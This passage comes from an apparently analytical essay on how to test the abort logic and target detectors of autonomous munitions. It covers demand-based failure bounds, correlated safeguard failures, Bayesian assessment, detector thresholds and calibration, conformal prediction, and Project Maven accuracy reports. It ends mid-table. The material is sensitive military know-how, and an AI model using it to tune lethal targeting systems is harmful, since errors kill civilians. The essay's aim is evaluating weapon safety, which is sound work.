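If a weapon misses 2 of 20 abort demands, its observed missed-abort rate is 10% and the upper bound on its true rate is 28%. Twenty demands are too few to distinguish a safeguard that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in four.

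### Counting demands, not flights

In all these formulas, *n* is the number of abort demands. A flight with no abort demand is evidence about false aborts but not about missed ones. If one run in 500 produces an abort demand, collecting 299 demands takes about 149,500 ordinary runs. At that rate, a maker that reports 10,000 flights without a missed abort has probably seen about 20 demands, which support an upper bound of 14% on the chance of missing a demanded abort.

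Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend counting per demand for any safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Abort logic is such a system.

Testers can avoid most of the flying by staging the demands. They can move a dummy towards the target during the approach, or present a vehicle that the detector is known to confuse with a tank, and 299 such trials might take weeks instead of decades. But a dummy in an open field at noon is an easier case than a farmer who steps out of a barn at dusk, four seconds before impact. The bound from staged trials applies to real demands only if the two kinds of demand are equally hard on average.

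If the mix of conditions in the trials differs from that in real use, testers can correct for the difference by weighting. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) expresses an automated car's overall failure rate as the sum of the failure rates for each type of scenario, weighted by how often that type occurs in real driving. Suppose a munition misses 2 of 200 staged abort demands in clear weather and 20 of 100 in fog. The raw failure rate is 7.3%. If fog accounts for a tenth of real demands, the weighted rate is 2.9%, and if it accounts for four tenths, 8.6%. A car maker can estimate such weights from traffic data, but a weapon's weights depend on where the next war takes place, so testers should report the rate for each condition and let the commander supply the weights.

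Analysts also have to decide which events were abort demands. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem for a car's safety monitor, which at each step either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. When the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later recordings usually show whether that was right. When it intervenes, the recordings can't show what the manoeuvre would have led to, so analysts have to reconstruct it. Similarly, after an aborted attack, analysts can only infer from the recording whether the strike would have been wrong. If they err towards judging that the abort was needed, they overcount successes.

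The formulas also assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can make a car commit a series of mistakes in a row. Suppose testers fly 30 sorties with ten staged demands each, and the light during each sortie largely determines whether the munition responds correctly. In the extreme case, all ten demands in a sortie succeed or fail together, so 300 clean results provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

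*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can build doubt about independence into the calculation. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, confidence in the monitor first rises as clean results accumulate and later falls, eventually to zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like a spell of easy conditions, which even a poor monitor could survive. To remove that suspicion, assessors need trials on different days, at different sites and in different weather rather than more trials of the same kind.

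### Why the failure rates of safeguards do not simply multiply

A designer could try to avoid long tests by measuring each safeguard's failure rate separately and multiplying the rates. Suppose the detector accepts a non-target in 1% of a representative set of missions. When testers stage a wrong attack in each of the same missions, the abort logic misses it in 5% of them, and an operator fails to stop it in 20%. If the three fail independently, a wrong strike occurs in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 of missions, or 1 in 10,000.

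Now suppose that 5% of the missions take place in fog, where all three safeguards do much worse, and that the averages stay the same.

| Conditions | Detector fails | Abort logic fails | Operator fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (5% of missions) | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| Clear (95% of missions) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 17% | 0.002% |
| Average | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |

Wrong strikes now occur in about 1 mission in 500, twenty times as often as the simple product suggests, and almost 99% of them occur in fog. Within each row the safeguards still fail independently, so the whole difference comes from the common cause, which nobody could detect from the three averages.

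Multiplying the rates works if testers measure each safeguard on the cases that the earlier ones let through. In this example, half of all false alarms arise in fog, so the abort logic misses 26% of false alarms instead of 5%. The operator then fails in 77% of the remaining cases, and 1% × 26% × 77% gives the correct 0.2%. To get those figures, testers have to run the safeguards together in the right mix of weather. If they flew only on clear days, they would measure a rate of about 1 in 43,000 instead of 1 in 500.

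Software engineers ran into the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to guard against programming errors. The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail too. A detector, abort logic and a human operator differ from each other much more than 27 programs do, but they may still fail together because all three may depend on the same camera.

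Tests expose the dependence more easily when joint failures are more frequent. In the fog example, 2,000 representative missions would produce about four wrong strikes where independence predicts 0.2, so the test would probably reveal it. At much lower rates, testing has almost no chance of doing so. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts that two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

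### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote about flight-control computers, which were typically required to have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

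They also looked at a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the trend towards fewer failures. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns in tests of a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the accumulated testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

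As a rule of thumb, an observer who knows nothing else about a system should give even odds that a failure-free period of any length will be followed by another equally long. After 299 clean abort demands, that observer should put the chance that the next 299 are clean at about one half.

No public requirement limits a munition's abort logic to one failure in a billion. Live testing becomes impractical at much higher failure rates than that, because a staged attack costs far more than a computer run. At 100 staged demands a day, a test range needs three days for a 1% bound, a month for 0.1%, and 82 years for one in a million. The practical limit for live trials is therefore somewhere near one in a thousand per demand, and higher if each trial destroys a munition. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who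 credit them with a fixed numerical limit for all software. The feasible limit depends on the system and the budget, and cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are correct.

Civil aviation authorities in the early 1990s responded to this limit by keeping the requirement and certifying software on the quality of its development instead. MIL-STD-882E takes a similar approach to weapon software. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence insufficient because good practice does not guarantee a particular failure rate. They preferred to design the software's surroundings so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so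 a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate protection. The equivalent for a munition is to reduce the number of abort demands. If a commander confines attacks to areas where a demand arises once in 5,000 runs instead of once in 500, wrong strikes fall tenfold, provided the remaining demands are no harder. This requires no change to the abort logic and no trials beyond the original 299.

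### What other evidence can add

Few engineers dispute this arithmetic, but many dispute that trials must provide all the proof. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

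Bayesian statistics provides a formal way to combine trial results with other evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which states how probable each possible failure rate is before the trials, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when the trials contain few or no failures, its unjustified details can determine the conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

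Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at or below a design goal ε, and *p* the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to establish. After *n* clean trials, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose a munition has a goal failure rate of 0.1% and a required rate of 1%. An assessor who is already 90% sure that it meets the goal reaches 95% confidence in the required rate after 83 clean demands, compared with 299 under the classical method. An assessor who is 50% sure needs 326, and one who is 10% sure needs 569. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that an automated car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million with a strong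 prior belief and 476 million with a weak one. The Bayesian method never supports a rate lower than the goal in the original belief, however many clean trials follow.

The saving depends on how well the 90% is justified. Suppose an assessor derives it from a maker's track record. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an assessor who begins with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* earlier projects can give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of success. To reach 90%, the maker needs eight earlier munitions of a similar kind, all with a true missed-abort rate of 0.1% or less. Showing that by testing would have taken 2,995 demands without a missed abort for each munition. Mathematical proof and code inspection can instead support a belief in simple abort rules, such as a timer or boundary check, but they currently provide little support for a belief in a learned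 detector.

After a failure during the trials, the result depends even more on the assumptions. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that reaches 95% confidence after a long run without failures and then fails once. If the log records only "a failure", a finite number of further successes restores that confidence in their calculation. If the log records whether the failure was a needless intervention or a missing one, the result depends on the prior. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate above zero for each type needs, in one of their examples, about a thousand times as many further successes as when the type is not recorded. If the prior allows that one type never occurs, no number of further successes restores the confidence. The calculation then uses the least favourable possibility, that a monitor good enough to meet the target would never fail in the way this one just did,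 so a single failure permanently refutes the claim that it meets the target. Testers should therefore log missed aborts and false aborts separately, because a combined count can make the weapon look better than the evidence allows.

Stress testing relies on a different assumption, that a system that handles hard conditions will also handle easier ones. If a steel cable holds twice its rated load, an engineer can be confident that it holds the rated load, because strength varies smoothly with stress. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks both this smoothness and a clear measure of stress. A detector that copes with dense fog may still mistake an unusually loaded tractor for a tank in full sunshine. Zhao and colleagues add that even after testers have covered every scenario on a list of difficult ones, the remaining risk in ordinary operation is unknown, because the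 list does not show how often each scenario occurs. Stress tests can find faults that hundreds of ordinary flights would miss, so they are a good way to improve abort logic. But to derive a failure rate from them, testers have to assume that real demands, including those nobody thought of, are no harder than the staged ones.

### Counting failures after fielding

Operational use can supply far more data than trials, and under real conditions. Suppose the records show three unintended engagements in 10,000 uses. The observed rate is 0.03% per use, with an exact binomial upper bound of about 0.078%. If one use in 500 produced an abort demand, there were about 20 demands, and if all three events were missed aborts, the missed-abort rate is 15%, with an upper bound of 34%. The weapon therefore looks safe in the areas where troops have used it, even though its abort logic looks poor. Commanders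 who move it to a more populated area need the missed-abort rate, because abort demands will probably be more frequent there.

#### When old trials still count

After each software update, the assessor must decide how much the old trials still count. They count in full if engineers can show that the change does not affect how the weapon handles an abort demand, for example because it only alters the format of a maintenance file. If the change affects the detector, the abort logic, the timing or the operator's display, the old trials were run on a different system, and their value depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

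Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the old version originally needed. The old version's test started from a 90% belief that it met its design goal, while the new version's test starts from only an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one. Even one percentage point of doubt that the new version is no worse requires more than a quarter as many miles as the original test.

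A change of surroundings has a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, leave software changes to future work and assume 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous for a car than winter driving. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Desert trials of a munition would count for even less in a forest, because few people would be 90% confident that the forest is no harder.

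After a team fixes a fault, the failure it caused should stay in the count until the repaired software has run for a long time without a failure arising from the fix. A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see such a run as the only way to become confident that it has not.

#### How monitoring raises an alarm

Commanders also want to know early if a fielded weapon is getting worse. Recalculating a 95% bound after every event is a poor way to find out, because each recalculation is another chance of a false alarm. Sequential methods, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, are designed for repeated checks.

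Suppose the trials supported a missed-abort rate of 1%, and the commander wants a warning if it rises to 5%. Analysts keep a running score that starts at zero. A missed abort is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 5, or 1.61. Each correct abort subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.04. The score never drops below zero, so years of good results can't hide a recent decline. If analysts set the alarm at 2.94, it will go off after two missed aborts with at most six correct ones between them, or after three missed aborts within 48 demands. A higher setting would cause fewer false alarms but detect a real decline later.

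The method's weakness in this setting is that data accumulate slowly. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% would typically take dozens of abort demands, which means tens of thousands of uses if there is one demand per 500 uses. Analysts can get an earlier warning by also scoring more frequent events, such as operators' rejections of the detector's proposals, but the rate of those events may change for reasons unrelated to the abort logic.

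#### Unreported events

Failure rates from field use include only the failures that someone notices and reports. If observers report a fraction *r* of unintended engagements, the recorded rate is *r* × the true rate *p*, and analysts have to divide the bound by *r*. With three reported events in 10,000 uses, the bound rises from 0.078% to 0.16% if half of all events are reported, and to 0.39% if a fifth are. More uses would make the estimate of *r* × *p* more precise but would leave *r* unknown.

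Errors in the counts probably make the weapon look safer than it is, because missed aborts are harder to detect than false ones. A false abort leaves an intact munition and an operator with reason to report it, while a missed abort destroys the munition and its camera, often in a place that the attacker's troops will not visit. Salako and Muhammad list uncertain counts as a limitation of their method and do not model them.

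Investigators can estimate *r* by examining a random sample of strikes without consulting the reports. If they find ten unintended engagements and the records contain five of them, the estimate is 50%, but with so few cases the true fraction could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. Dividing the original bound on unintended engagements by 22% raises it to 0.35%, more than four times as high. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is only 90%.

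## Testing target detectors on recorded data

The detector is the cheapest of the three safeguards to test, because engineers can run it on recorded images or radar returns without a flight test. Recordings can supply thousands of examples, compared with dozens from a test range. The results are stronger evidence if the recordings resemble the place where troops will use the weapon and come from many different scenes.

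### Choosing the threshold

Testers need recordings in which people have labelled each object as a target or a non-target. The detector gives every object a score, and the testers calculate two rates for each threshold they want to try. The detection rate is the share of real targets that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a rising curve, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. An invented detector might have these four points on its curve:

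| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.02% |

Which setting is best depends on costs and on how common targets are. Suppose a fraction π of all objects are targets, missing a target costs *M*, and accepting a non-target costs *A*. With detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, the average cost per object is

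π × (1 − *D*) × *M* + (1 − π) × *F* × *A*

Expected loss is lowest where the slope of the curve equals (1 − π)*A* / (π*M*). If both errors carry equal weight, the best of the four settings is 0.5 when half of all objects are targets and 0.9 when only one in 1,000 is, even though the weapon misses 40% of the tanks at 0.9.

Testers can measure *D* and *F*, and intelligence can provide a rough estimate of π. The ratio of *A* to *M* is a judgement about how many missed tanks are as bad as destroying one tractor and killing its driver, and Directive 3000.09 leaves that judgement to each programme. An engineer who keeps a default threshold of 0.5 is also choosing a ratio, probably without realising it.

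Research papers on detectors often report mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and mAP averages it over all thresholds and object categories. It is useful for ranking detectors, but a weapon operates at one threshold, and two detectors with the same mAP can have very different false-alarm rates there. Whatever measure testers use, they have to check the chosen threshold on fresh recordings, because a threshold chosen for its performance on one set of recordings will usually perform worse on another.

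### When real targets are rare

Take the 0.5 setting, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, and send the munition over an area where one object in 1,000 is a real target. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets, of which the detector accepts 95. There are also 99,900 non-targets, of which it accepts 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 accepted objects, about 9%, are targets. The general formula is

P(target, given that the detector accepts the object) = π*D* / [π*D* + (1 − π)*F*]

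| Targets among all objects | Share of accepted objects that are targets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The same detector's reports of tanks are almost always right for an armoured column and almost always wrong over countryside with a few scattered tanks. Test sets with equal numbers of tanks and tractors are easy to assemble, but their high proportion of tanks makes them more like the armoured column than the countryside.

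For a weapon that searches a wide area and attacks the first object it accepts, this greatly increases the number of attacks that later safeguards must stop. At one target per 1,000 objects, 91 of every 100 attacks would need to be aborted. Even if the abort logic stopped nine in ten of those attacks and never aborted a correct one, about nine wrong strikes would remain alongside nine correct ones. To raise the share of real targets among accepted objects to 90%, the detector alone would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% at the same detection rate. Demonstrating that rate requires testing the detector on about 28,000 independent non-targets without a single false alarm. A commander can get a similar improvement by confining the search to an area where one object in ten is a target.

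Engineers also count false alarms per image or per square kilometre, because what counts as an object is often unclear when a camera sweeps over hedges, roofs and haystacks. At 0.2 false alarms per square kilometre, a munition that scans 50 square kilometres will raise about ten, no matter how few tanks are there.

Reports on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video with AI, show how much the choice of measure matters. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in late 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project, reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both can be true if the first figure is the share of real objects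 that the algorithm identified correctly and the second is the share of its detections that were wrong.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Many networks are overconfident, so an object that scores 0.9 as a tank may have less than a 90% chance of being one. This happens because engineers train the networks to rank the correct label highest, and training usually keeps pushing scores towards 1 after the ranking is already right.

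To measure calibration, testers sort objects into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that really are targets. If 150 of 200 objects scoring around 0.9 turn out to be targets, the score is 15 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error combines the groups into one number:

Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share of targets in group *b* − average score in group *b*|

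Here *n*ᵦ is the number of objects in group *b* and *n* the total. The average can be small even when the error is large among the few highest scores, which are the ones that lead to attacks. Engineers can repair poor calibration by using separate data to rescale the scores, for example by changing 0.9 to 0.75. Rescaling keeps the objects in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change and the detector gets no better at telling tanks from tractors.

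Calibration also goes wrong when targets become rarer. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are tanks. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a tank. Where only one object in 1,000 is a tank, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%. Abort logic that breaks off an attack when confidence falls below 0.6 would let this one continue, because the score is still 0.9.

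### Many frames from few scenes

Nine hundred pictures of the same tank, which a video camera can record in half a minute, are much weaker evidence of how well a detector works than pictures of 900 different tanks. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. They gave the model no further training and were not trying to build a good classifier. The model named the right kind of vehicle in 81% of the pictures from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third, and the team linked the differences to video quality.

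If the 289 pictures were independent and the model got 70% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error would be about five points either way. The second video alone is some 25 points below that average, so a fourth could easily fall outside the margin. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering. With *m* pictures per video, and a correlation ρ between the results for two pictures from the same video, *n* pictures are worth about

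*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, the 289 pictures would be worth about six. A second TNO collection has 1,813 pictures from 80 videos, shot in France and Norway. At the same ρ it would be worth about 153, so six times as many pictures would carry roughly 25 times as much information.

Repetition also inflates scores when testers split a collection at random, because nearly identical frames of one vehicle end up in both the training and test sets. Testers can avoid this by putting all frames from a scene in the same set.

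Repeated frames are of some use inside a weapon. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson explains that early Maven algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so detections flickered on and off and distracted the operators. Averaging over a second of video would steady the display, but it would not help with a tractor that looks like a tank when seen from the north, because it would look like one in all thirty frames.

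### Losses under new conditions

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path and works in darkness and through cloud. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, flew such a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and collected more than 194,000 images. They tested ten classifiers, first on a random split of the data and then on splits in which one condition differed between training and testing.

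| What differed in the test | Training images | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Terrain | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The altered tests also had fewer training images, which accounts for part of the drop. The smaller training sets cannot account for most of it, because the polarisation and steepness tests used the same number of images and one result is almost twice the other.

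The classifiers were trained on views angled 15 degrees below the horizontal, and the best scored 63% at 30 degrees but only 21% at 60. A munition may search at a shallow angle and then dive steeply, so the detector's view can change most during the approach, when the abort logic relies on it. Testers should therefore record whole approaches, including the last few seconds.

In the terrain test, the classifiers were trained on open ground and tested in a city, a factory and woodland. The classifier that did best on the random split fell to 19.5% accuracy, and to 2.7% in woodland, about the same as guessing among 40 types. The one that did best in new terrain had ranked fifth on the random split. A programme that chooses its detector by its score on familiar data may therefore miss the one that works best in new terrain.

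These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a weapon that only has to tell tanks from everything else, because some of the 40 types are similar cars from different makers. They also measure correct naming and give little information about false alarms. But when the task was to find the vehicles as well as name them, the best mAP also fell in new terrain, from 95.5 to 37.2.

For decades the standard test was much easier. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s, and that classifiers reach nearly 99% accuracy on its basic version. In that version, according to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the training images were taken at an angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15. The vehicles are on grass, in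 the middle of the picture. A contractor could truthfully quote 99% after showing only that its classifier still works when the viewing angle changes by two degrees.

Another TNO team tested the effect of camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicles and found that they performed substantially worse on real camouflaged ones. Adding artificial camouflage to the training images raised mAP by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, a rough indication of how much performance the original detectors had lost. The test pictures were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar classes apart, whereas from a kilometre away a detector would also have to find the vehicle.

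Weather and season are harder to assess because the recordings are often missing. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting airborne drones, notes that existing collections often cover bad weather too thinly to support reliable generalisation. A false-alarm rate measured on such a collection does not show how often the detector will raise false alarms in fog, when several safeguards may fail together.

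When testers try detectors on unfamiliar vehicles, broad categories can hide the most important error, which is confusing civilian vehicles with military ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests existing detectors on new military recordings and merges cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class. That is reasonable for comparing models trained on civilian images, but a detector could score perfectly without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

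Decoys are less well documented, because the collections described above consist of real vehicles. A false-alarm rate measured on tractors does not apply to decoys, which are built to look like targets. The only safe course is to count decoys as a separate category, with their own trials and error bound.

### Maven's accuracy since 2024

Maven has more public accuracy figures than any other military detector, but it mostly flags objects for people to check, so its record is indirect evidence about weapons. The best-known figures are from 2024, when the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and 30% in snow. Read literally, these are detection rates, which don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

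Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%, and the algorithms could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Scores began to recover after the Americans gathered new images and had the algorithms retrained, but this took time and would have come too late for a weapon used in the first weeks of a war. Manson also reports that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance, which is a reason to treat the comparison with soldiers cautiously.

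The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. An algorithm has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but Manson says in the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only lens can interrupt tracking. She said attempts to put target recognition on the drones themselves had "not been successful". People she spoke to expected commanders to tolerate more error at sea than on land, since fewer civilians would be nearby.

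By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven Smart System, software that displays Maven's detections with other data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). No newer overall accuracy figure appears to be public. Shabibi (2026, *Maven's dawn*) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm, though the number of strikes its algorithms assisted is classified. The published percentages all lack a sample size, a threshold and a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the programme can calculate an upper confidence bound from them.

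### Detectors that can abstain

Recorded data cannot cover every condition, so designers may let a detector abstain instead of forcing it to choose a label. One approach is to measure how far a new picture lies from the training pictures, for example by comparing the network's internal representations of them, and give no label if the distance exceeds a limit. Engineers can set the limit so that it rejects, say, 5% of familiar objects. It is much harder to establish what share of unfamiliar objects it rejects, because testers can measure this only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to collect. The method may also fail to reject a combine harvester that resembles a tank, because its picture may lie close to the training pictures.

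Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. It produces a set of labels, such as {tank} or {tank, tractor}, instead of a single one. In the common "split" version, engineers set aside *n* labelled examples that they did not use for training. For each example they calculate a misfit value, such as 1 minus the score the detector gave to the correct label. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take as a cutoff the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new object's set then contains every label whose misfit value is no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee is

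P(the set contains the object's true label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any detector, good or bad, if the *n* examples and the new object are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when their order is shuffled. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Exchangeability makes the new object's misfit value equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 values, and the guarantee follows. With 999 examples and α at 5%, the cutoff is the 950th smallest misfit value.

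A cautious design would accept an object only when its set is exactly {tank} and abstain otherwise. But the 95% is an average over all objects and over possible draws of the calibration examples, not the share of objects marked {tank} that are tanks. Suppose 1,000 objects include one tank, and the detector assigns {tank} to that tank and to 50 tractors but gets every other set right. It meets the 95% guarantee, yet 50 of the 51 objects it accepts are tractors.

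Engineers can get a guarantee for each category by calculating a separate cutoff for it. The probability of leaving the label "tractor" out of a tractor's set is then at most α, which also limits how often a tractor can be marked {tank}. For an α of 0.1%, they need at least 999 tractors, since with fewer the method has to put "tractor" into every set. The guarantee doesn't cover objects whose type is missing from the list of labels.

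The larger weakness is the assumption of exchangeability, which fails when the weapon moves to new surroundings. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations "all too common". In tests on medical images, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on data like the calibration data and failed after a change in either the images or the mix of categories. A change in the mix is easy to overlook, since a munition could lose its guarantee over the same fields in the same light if more of the vehicles were tractors.

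*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that a change in the share of difficult cases has the same effect. Suppose the sets contain the true label 96% of the time in clear weather and 76% in fog. If 5% of the calibration examples come from fog, the average is 95%. If fog makes up 40% of real use, the average falls to 88%. The shift can also be far larger. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, measured the shift in misfit values on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the old values). The shift was between 0.68 and 0.96 in the tasks where the method failed catastrophically.

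Engineers can recalibrate a detector with labelled examples from the new surroundings, but in a war somebody has to collect and label them first. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled examples and derives a lower limit on how often the prediction set contains the true label, which depends on how far conditions have shifted. In tests on standard collections of small images, the method lost less of its reliability but produced larger sets, which for a weapon mean more abstentions. The limit also requires a bound on the shift, which is hard to justify for a battlefield that nobody has yet recorded.

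### Abstention has to stop the attack

The effect of a detector's abstention depends on how the software handles it. Before commitment, an object without an accepted label is not a target, and the munition keeps searching. After commitment, if the software treats an abstention as a missing measurement, it will keep the earlier label "tank" until something replaces it, and the munition will continue its dive towards an object that the detector can no longer identify.

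Suppose that in 100 attacks that should be aborted, the detector abstains during the approach in 80. If every abstention triggers an abort in time, at most 20 aborts are missed. If 30 of the 80 abstentions come after the abort deadline, up to 50 are missed. If the software ignores abstentions and nothing else intervenes, all 100 are missed, even though the detector's own test results are just as good. Testers therefore need to record when the detector abstained and what the munition did next.

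Designers could instead have the munition refer doubtful cases to the operator. In a veto design, referral changes nothing unless the operator acts, and in an approval design its value depends on how carefully the operator looks. In a passage Kraus quotes from Manson's book, one officer who reviewed Maven's detections described agreeing with them in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Aborting on every abstention can stop attacks that should continue, so the same test report should include the false-abort rate. If the detector abstains in 15 of 100 such attacks, that rate is at least 15%, and it might be several times higher in fog. Leaving abstentions out of the count would hide these false aborts. For example, a detector that labels only 60% of cases, and is right in 99% of those, gives a correct answer in about 59% of all cases.

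## Checking abort logic by analysis, simulation and induced faults

Engineers can check most of the abort logic without launching anything, because it is ordinary software that reads a few signals and selects the munition's next action. They can search its possible behaviour by computer, then feed the real flight computer wrong or missing signals on a bench. These methods cover far more situations than a test range can stage, but a clean result from them is weaker evidence about the missed-abort rate than a clean result from live trials.

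### Five states and two rules

A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The munition that hunts armoured vehicles needs only five states.

| State | What the munition does | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans the area | Track, when the detector accepts an object |
| Track | Follows the object without attacking | Search, if it loses the object or the operator rejects it; committed, if all conditions for an attack hold |
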